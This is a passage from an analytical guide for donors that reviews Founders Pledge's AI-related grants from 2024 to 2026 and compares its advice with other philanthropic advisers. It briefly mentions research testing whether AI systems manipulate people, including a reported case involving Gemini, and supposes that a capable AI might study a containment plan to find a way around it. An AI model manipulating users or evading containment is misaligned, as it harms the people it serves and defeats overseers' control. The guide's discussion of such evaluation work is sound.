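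Founders Pledge noted that funding had been strong late in the year and promised to spend the vast majority of the balance in the coming quarters. A reserve lets the fund act quickly in a crisis. But the guide warns that highly capable AI could arrive within a few years, and if so, money left unspent for two years loses some of its value.

A gift to the fund does not support all four recommended organizations. None of the four was among the fund's ten grantees in 2025, and only FAR.AI and CLTR received any of the AI grants that Founders Pledge announced for the first half of 2026. A donor who wants to support legal research would do better to give directly to LawAI.

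The people choosing the grants have changed too. Christian Ruhl managed the fund in 2024 and co-led it through 2025 and part of 2026. Libbie Prescott led the wider program when Founders Pledge published *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, its overview of 2025. By September 2026 neither was on the team page, which listed Matt Lerner, who has headed the research team since 2021, the AI researcher Sammy Martin, and a research assistant. The earlier grants are therefore only partial evidence of how well the current team chooses.

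### Dialogues and active grantmaking

Founders Pledge launched the fund with a special focus on international stability, which helps explain why so much of its AI money has gone to talks. It supports both unofficial (Track II) and semi-official (Track 1.5) dialogues. These keep experts in touch when official relations break down, but they reduce risk only if what the participants learn reaches people in power. A small grant of $50,000 to the Brookings and Hoover institutions paid for roundtables and briefings for US officials to help pass on those lessons.

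Founders Pledge estimates that all philanthropists together spend $1 million to $4 million a year on such programs involving the US. Its own six dialogue grants in 2025, including two on nuclear weapons, totaled $930,000, equal to about a quarter of the higher estimate or nearly all of the lower one. So the field is neglected, but the fund may already have paid for its best opportunities.

Some of the fund's projects began as ideas from Founders Pledge staff. When staff see a need for a project that doesn't exist, they find a team, help design the work and provide the first money, which Founders Pledge calls active grantmaking. In 2024, for example, policymakers complained to staff that nobody was coordinating the many unofficial talks. Founders Pledge and the US National Academy of Sciences then designed the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a forum that was to meet twice a year.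 The grant was $429,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*.

A project that a funder invents is less likely to have gone ahead without that funder's money. But the staff are judging a proposal they helped write, often with no competing proposals to compare it with. The Conclave has since attracted other funders, which suggests that people outside Founders Pledge also see value in it.

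### The AI grants from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, Founders Pledge began working with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, on the dangers of AI competition between the US and China. A group of donors and the fund together provided $300,000. Carnegie was to work with AI labs and officials, host Track II talks and find ways to build safety into any large public-private AI project. Global Shield, which campaigns for governments to prepare for all kinds of global catastrophe, received $550,000 from the fund and six Founders Pledge members. Open Philanthropy lists a larger grant to Global Shield, of $2,320,000.

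These sums include money from other donors, so they are higher than the fund's own spending. Before 2025 the fund had granted only about $1.9 million in total. Founders Pledge also advises on grants that outside philanthropists pay for directly. In January 2024, Carnegie received one of these for a different project, and at $2,504,000 it was larger than the fund's total grants in 2025.

The fund's ten grants in 2025 came to about $1.68 million. Seven of them, worth about $990,000, had a stated AI component:

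| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | $250,000 | Talks on AI between experts from the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI and on AI in biology |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | A government placement in AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on superintelligence and related threats |
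| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Adding AI to the training of arms control experts |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | About 14 news stories and one journalist's salary for a year |
| Brookings and Hoover institutions | $50,000 | Roundtables and briefings linked to US–China talks on AI |

Almost two thirds of the AI money, $640,000, went to talks. None of the AI money went to a project that Founders Pledge described as technical safety research. An eighth grant, $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war, had a small AI element, and counting it in full would raise the AI total to $1.39 million. The CNAS talks are unusual because they bring together friendly governments instead of rivals. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the world's production of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so any limits on AI would need their cooperation.

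The emphasis shifted to testing AI systems in the first half of 2026, when Founders Pledge announced five grants worth about $1.16 million:

| Recipient | From the fund | From members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | Tests of whether AI manipulates people, for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | – | Coordination among about 130 organizations working on AI and biosecurity |
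| Apart Research | $100,000 | $100,000 | A team measuring manipulation for the same EU office |
| CLTR | $100,000 | – | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | – | A public dashboard for comparing test results |

The three testing grants, to FAR.AI, Apart and EvalEval, total $763,000. The same model can get different scores on the same test because testers don't record the conditions. EvalEval addresses this with a shared data format that makes the results comparable.

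Members gave $200,000 of the total, which leaves about $960,000 from the fund, or 13 percent of its December balance. The fund may also have made grants on other risks in those months. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists the Future Matters grant as $295,960 and dates it to July. Currency conversion may explain the small difference, since Future Matters is based in Berlin.

Of the guide's four priorities, coordination received the most AI money in 2025 and government capacity the most in early 2026. The testing grants also pay for technical work, but its main purpose is to help regulators. Resilience has received little money. CLTR is probably the recommended organization for that priority, but its grant is for defending institutions that test AI before release, which is prevention. Even the earlier $156,770 CNAS study was mostly about prevention and response.

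The fund supported talks again in October 2026, giving $100,000 to continue the Asilomar Dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, according to the November version of Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. The money pays for annual meetings, working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises, whose recommendations go to the United Nations. Two other grants that month, totalling $150,000, concerned conflict in space.

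### Results so far

Founders Pledge has published much more about what its AI grants pay for than about what they have achieved. The clearest success connected with them is Google's work to make Gemini less manipulative after FAR.AI exposed the problem, but that happened before the 2026 grant. The US testing body CAISI also adopted EvalEval's data format before the new funding. These earlier results are good reasons to expect more from both teams.

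The EU grants may also have come late. Apart's task force was to run for six months and finish before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so it must have started by early February, but the fund dates its payment to June. The money may have let Apart do more, though the work had probably already begun. FAR.AI, with over $30 million already committed, might also have found another way to pay for its tests.

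Global Shield has a stronger record. It held a policy summit in September 2024 and worked with Congress to require a review of the government's plans for operating through a disaster. Founders Pledge also mentions a risk assessment that the research organization RAND published after the summit, but doesn't show that the summit influenced it. For most of the dialogues, the public record covers only Founders Pledge's funding and the intended topics. A donor considering the fund should ask for examples of officials who changed a decision because of a dialogue.

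## Comparing the guide with other advice to donors

Few results have been published, so a donor may want to compare Founders Pledge's advice with that of people who used different methods. Founders Pledge's own guides to other dangers are a useful place to start, because they help a donor separate its general method from its views on AI.

### The guides to nuclear war and pandemics

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* draws on interviews with policymakers and on data about funding and preparedness. It mainly argues that the worst biological catastrophes would be disproportionately worse than other pandemics and are disproportionately neglected. Founders Pledge sees the same pattern in nuclear war and climate change.

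Suppose a pandemic that kills 10 million people is ten times as likely as one that kills a billion. The larger one still accounts for ten times as many expected deaths. A donor should therefore favor work on preventing the larger one, unless it already gets most of the money or is much harder to prevent.

The resulting advice is to hedge against the failure of the usual ways of reducing risk. Resilience to AI, one of Barnes's four priorities, is an example of such a hedge. Another is the GCR Fund's grant for research on how to end a nuclear war, since that research would matter only after deterrence had failed.

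The method fits AI less well in some respects. In biology, Founders Pledge can favor "threat-agnostic" measures, such as good masks, which help whatever the pathogen is. But a capable AI system, unlike a virus, might study a containment plan and look for a way around it. Donors also have less experience to learn from. According to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on donors in this field, some of the dangers may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback about which strategies work.

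The argument that the field is neglected also differs between catastrophic biological risks and AI. A former US official told Founders Pledge that work on catastrophic biological risks would not get funded without philanthropists, and others described the government as tired of hearing about COVID. In AI, large sums are arriving quickly from companies and their foundations, so a donor has to check more often whether a funding gap still exists.

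The biological guide has a checklist worth copying, which helps grantmakers spot projects that might spread dangerous knowledge or make a rival government feel threatened. AI projects can do both. For example, a test for dangerous abilities may show others how to bring them out.

### Three outside sources

Tyler John wrote *The Foundation Layer* for major philanthropists, and it was online by March 2026. He argues that AI able to do everything humans can do may be only a few years away. He warns of loss of control, new weapons such as engineered pathogens, and power concentrated in few hands. On the opening page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The Foundation Layer*, John calls the solutions "mostly clear, tractable". The evidence on the Founders Pledge grants would not support that much confidence in tractability.

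Michael Dickens published a review of the field in September 2025. Rethink Priorities, where Barnes was once an intern, commissioned the review, but the views are Dickens's own. It covers 34 areas and lists 77 organizations, but he spent three months on it and examined only two areas closely: advocacy about extinction risk from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He has no background in policy and admits that he spent an hour on some topics that could fill a doctoral thesis.

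*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), reviews individual organizations. Mowshowitz has helped choose grants three times for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn created, and much of what he knows comes from applications to the fund. He gives each organization a high, medium or low confidence level, and means even "low" as praise. He relied heavily on rules of thumb because he didn't have time to investigate every promising applicant. This is still the latest full edition, because he didn't have time to renew it this season, as he explains in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

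| | Barnes | John | Dickens | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Philanthropists, especially entrepreneurs | Major philanthropists | People who already accept that AI could cause extinction | Donors of any size |
| Method | Choose a problem, then vet organizations | Argue from threats to solutions | Look for neglected kinds of work | Judge organizations, partly on private information |
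| Priorities | Resilience, government capacity, coordination, technical research | Alignment, nonproliferation, pandemic defense, spreading power, talent | Advocacy to policymakers, drafting laws, animal welfare | Influence on labs and governments, unconventional technical research |
| Recipients | Four organizations and a fund | A fund, plus suggested organizations and advisers | Project ideas, with groups already working on them | Dozens of organizations, with Lightcone Infrastructure first |
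| Date | June 2024 | By March 2026 | September 2025 | November 2025 |

John's five areas overlap with Barnes's four. Alignment falls under technical research, technology for verifying treaties supports coordination, and pandemic defenses are a form of resilience. John's main additions are talent and the concentration of power. To address concentration of power, John proposes model audits, human oversight of advanced AI and new economic mechanisms. Founders Pledge also lists extreme concentration of power among the dangers of AI, so the disagreement is about whether it needs its own program.

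### Where $100,000 would go

A donor might have $100,000, want to reduce the risk from AI and know nobody in the field. Founders Pledge would point this donor to its GCR Fund or to one of the four organizations. The most direct way to follow John's advice would be to give to the Foundation Layer Fund, which he manages and which makes grants in his five areas. The fund's donation page, the Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*, describes those areas but lists no grants, so the donor should ask for a list.

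A donor who followed Dickens would fund people who brief policymakers or draft laws. Balsa Research, a group that Mowshowitz founded to work on US shipping law, budgets about $80,000 for a part-time legislative drafter. If AI work costs about the same, the $100,000 might pay for one drafter and some of the meetings to present the draft.

Mowshowitz would choose Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. He puts its marginal costs at about $3 million a year, some of which the venue earns back, so a $100,000 gift would cover around 3 percent. He discloses that he sits on the board of Lightcone's former parent organization and publishes on LessWrong. *My 2025 donations so far* describes a donor's gift of the same amount to Lightcone, made largely out of respect for the judgment of its leader, Oliver Habryka. SFF matched the gift.

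Dickens prefers advocacy to research mostly because he thinks it is more neglected. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for it. He also thinks research pays off too slowly. Building a policy field might take 10 to 20 years, while the forecasts he cites give a 25 to 75 percent chance of transformative AI within 5 to 10 years. Barnes's timeline is only somewhat longer, so the two could agree about timing and still disagree about how much more research governments need.

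Perhaps few people do advocacy because it is hard or because it backfires. Dickens replies that peaceful protests increased public support in the studies he reviewed, and infers that milder advocacy probably does no harm either. He has no direct evidence for that inference, and concedes that people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default. He is also encouraged by SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it. That the bill came so close to becoming law suggests that such laws are possible, though the veto shows how much opposition they face.

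His review also predates the EU's new enforcement powers and the US order on testing. Europe now has a law to enforce, which supports Barnes's priority of building government capacity. The case for drafting new laws is stronger in the US, which relies on an executive order.

John includes alignment among his five areas, while none of the four top projects in Dickens's review is technical. Dickens left technical research out because it has more money and because other grantmakers with more expertise already look for neglected ideas there, so the omission is weak evidence about the research's value. Mowshowitz agrees that funding has grown but still sees several organizations that could use large gifts, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A donor who can't judge research proposals has more reason to leave this choice to a fund.

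The value of resilience work depends on what an AI catastrophe would look like. Mowshowitz has medium confidence in ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a nuclear war, and considers it a better choice for donors who think AI might cause such a war than for those who don't. The same reasoning applies to John's spending on pandemic defenses. If the main danger is an AI system that outwits everyone, food supplies and masks help much less. Dickens worries mainly about misalignment and wants laws that could by themselves prevent extinction, which helps explain why preparing for the aftermath is not among his top projects.

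By Founders Pledge's test of room for more funding, FAR.AI would gain little from another $100,000. Mowshowitz warns donors against relying only on this test. He argues that if everyone waits until a project is about to close, organizations learn to put their best work at risk, and frugal ones lose out. He would also reward people for what they have already done. His warning is a good reason to support a trusted organization before it is desperate, but it doesn't make a small gift to a well-funded organization important.

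The donor could have more influence at a smaller organization. On Mowshowitz's scale, an organization with "low" funding needs could meet them in full with less than about $250,000, so $100,000 would cover at least 40 percent. One such organization, Intelligence Rising, runs role-playing exercises about AI for decision-makers, and he has high confidence in it. Advice is harder to get for someone giving $100,000. SFF requires at least $250,000 from anyone joining a funding round, and the adviser Longview Philanthropy serves people who give more than $1 million a year.

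### Different verdicts on the same organizations

Mowshowitz also reviewed all four organizations that Founders Pledge recommends. He has high confidence in the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), medium confidence in FAR.AI, and low confidence in CLTR and LawAI.

His verdict on CLTR is the most useful to a donor because he gives specific reasons. People who had looked into CLTR told him it does good work. He worries about the size of its budget, about policy proposals he finds too moderate, and about whether Britain can still influence other countries, as Founders Pledge expects it to. A donor can investigate Britain's influence without settling anything else about AI, for example by looking for foreign rules that copied British ones.

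The disagreement about LawAI is narrower. Mowshowitz is sure that it should get some money but unsure about its plans to grow a lot. He has high confidence in a much smaller program that pays academics modest stipends to move into AI safety and has a contact at LawAI. A donor with $100,000 could ask to fund only that program.

### When advisers agree

EIP comes out of this comparison looking best. Founders Pledge recommends it, Mowshowitz has high confidence in it, and John chose to run his fund there. But these three signs of approval are closely connected:

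- John works for EIP as its Senior AI Program Officer, and EIP raises money for its own core costs alongside his fund.
- Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, already sent readers to a Founders Pledge write-up for examples of EIP's work. His 2025 edition repeats most of that entry almost word for word.
- EIP advises donors, and the $400,000 from Open Philanthropy was partly to support that advice and EIP's own fundraising. Open Philanthropy has also funded Founders Pledge.

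These ties reduce how much a donor learns from the agreement between guides, though they are public and nothing about them suggests misconduct. Suppose that half of all candidate organizations are good, and that a guide recommends 80 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the rest. One recommendation raises the chance that an organization is good from 50 to 67 percent, and three independent recommendations raise it to 89 percent. If the second and third guides copy the first, the chance stays at 67 percent.

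EIP is probably somewhere in between, because Mowshowitz did some checking himself. He writes that private information confirmed several big wins for EIP, including better safety practices at a major AI lab. As an SFF recommender, he also allocated money to EIP and later wished he had given it more. His high rating for EIP as an adviser to donors is weaker evidence, because he had not reviewed that work and was judging from what he had seen elsewhere.

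Donors have good reason to rely on such connected people. Only someone close to a lab can find out whether a conversation there changed its safety practices, and an outsider would miss the achievements that EIP can't publicize. John's job may also help him hear early about projects that need money. Mowshowitz thinks the best giving opportunities are those a donor knows firsthand, because other funders have probably already paid for the ones everyone can see. He encourages donors to exchange information with people they trust, but he worries about handing too many decisions to large institutions.

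Donors who change advisers may not get new judgment either. This season Mowshowitz is directing attention to Lightcone Commons, a new service for philanthropists who don't want to build their own foundation. It was founded by Habryka, who leads Lightcone. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he has helped distribute over $150 million through SFF and three other funding programs. Two of those, the Long Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, are among the alternatives listed in the 2025 review. Habryka has a lot of relevant experience, but donors who choose between these options may be relying on his judgment in each case.

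In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that the funders' wealth is connected as well, because Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, both have much of their money tied to AI. Chen asks what would happen if leading AI companies lost around 80 percent of their value within two years. One respondent thought the chance of this was probably above 10 percent. After such a crash, organizations with several large backers could lose many of them at once, and a donor whose money came from elsewhere might be the only one still able to give. Another respondent suggested that losing these donors might be fine, because funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.
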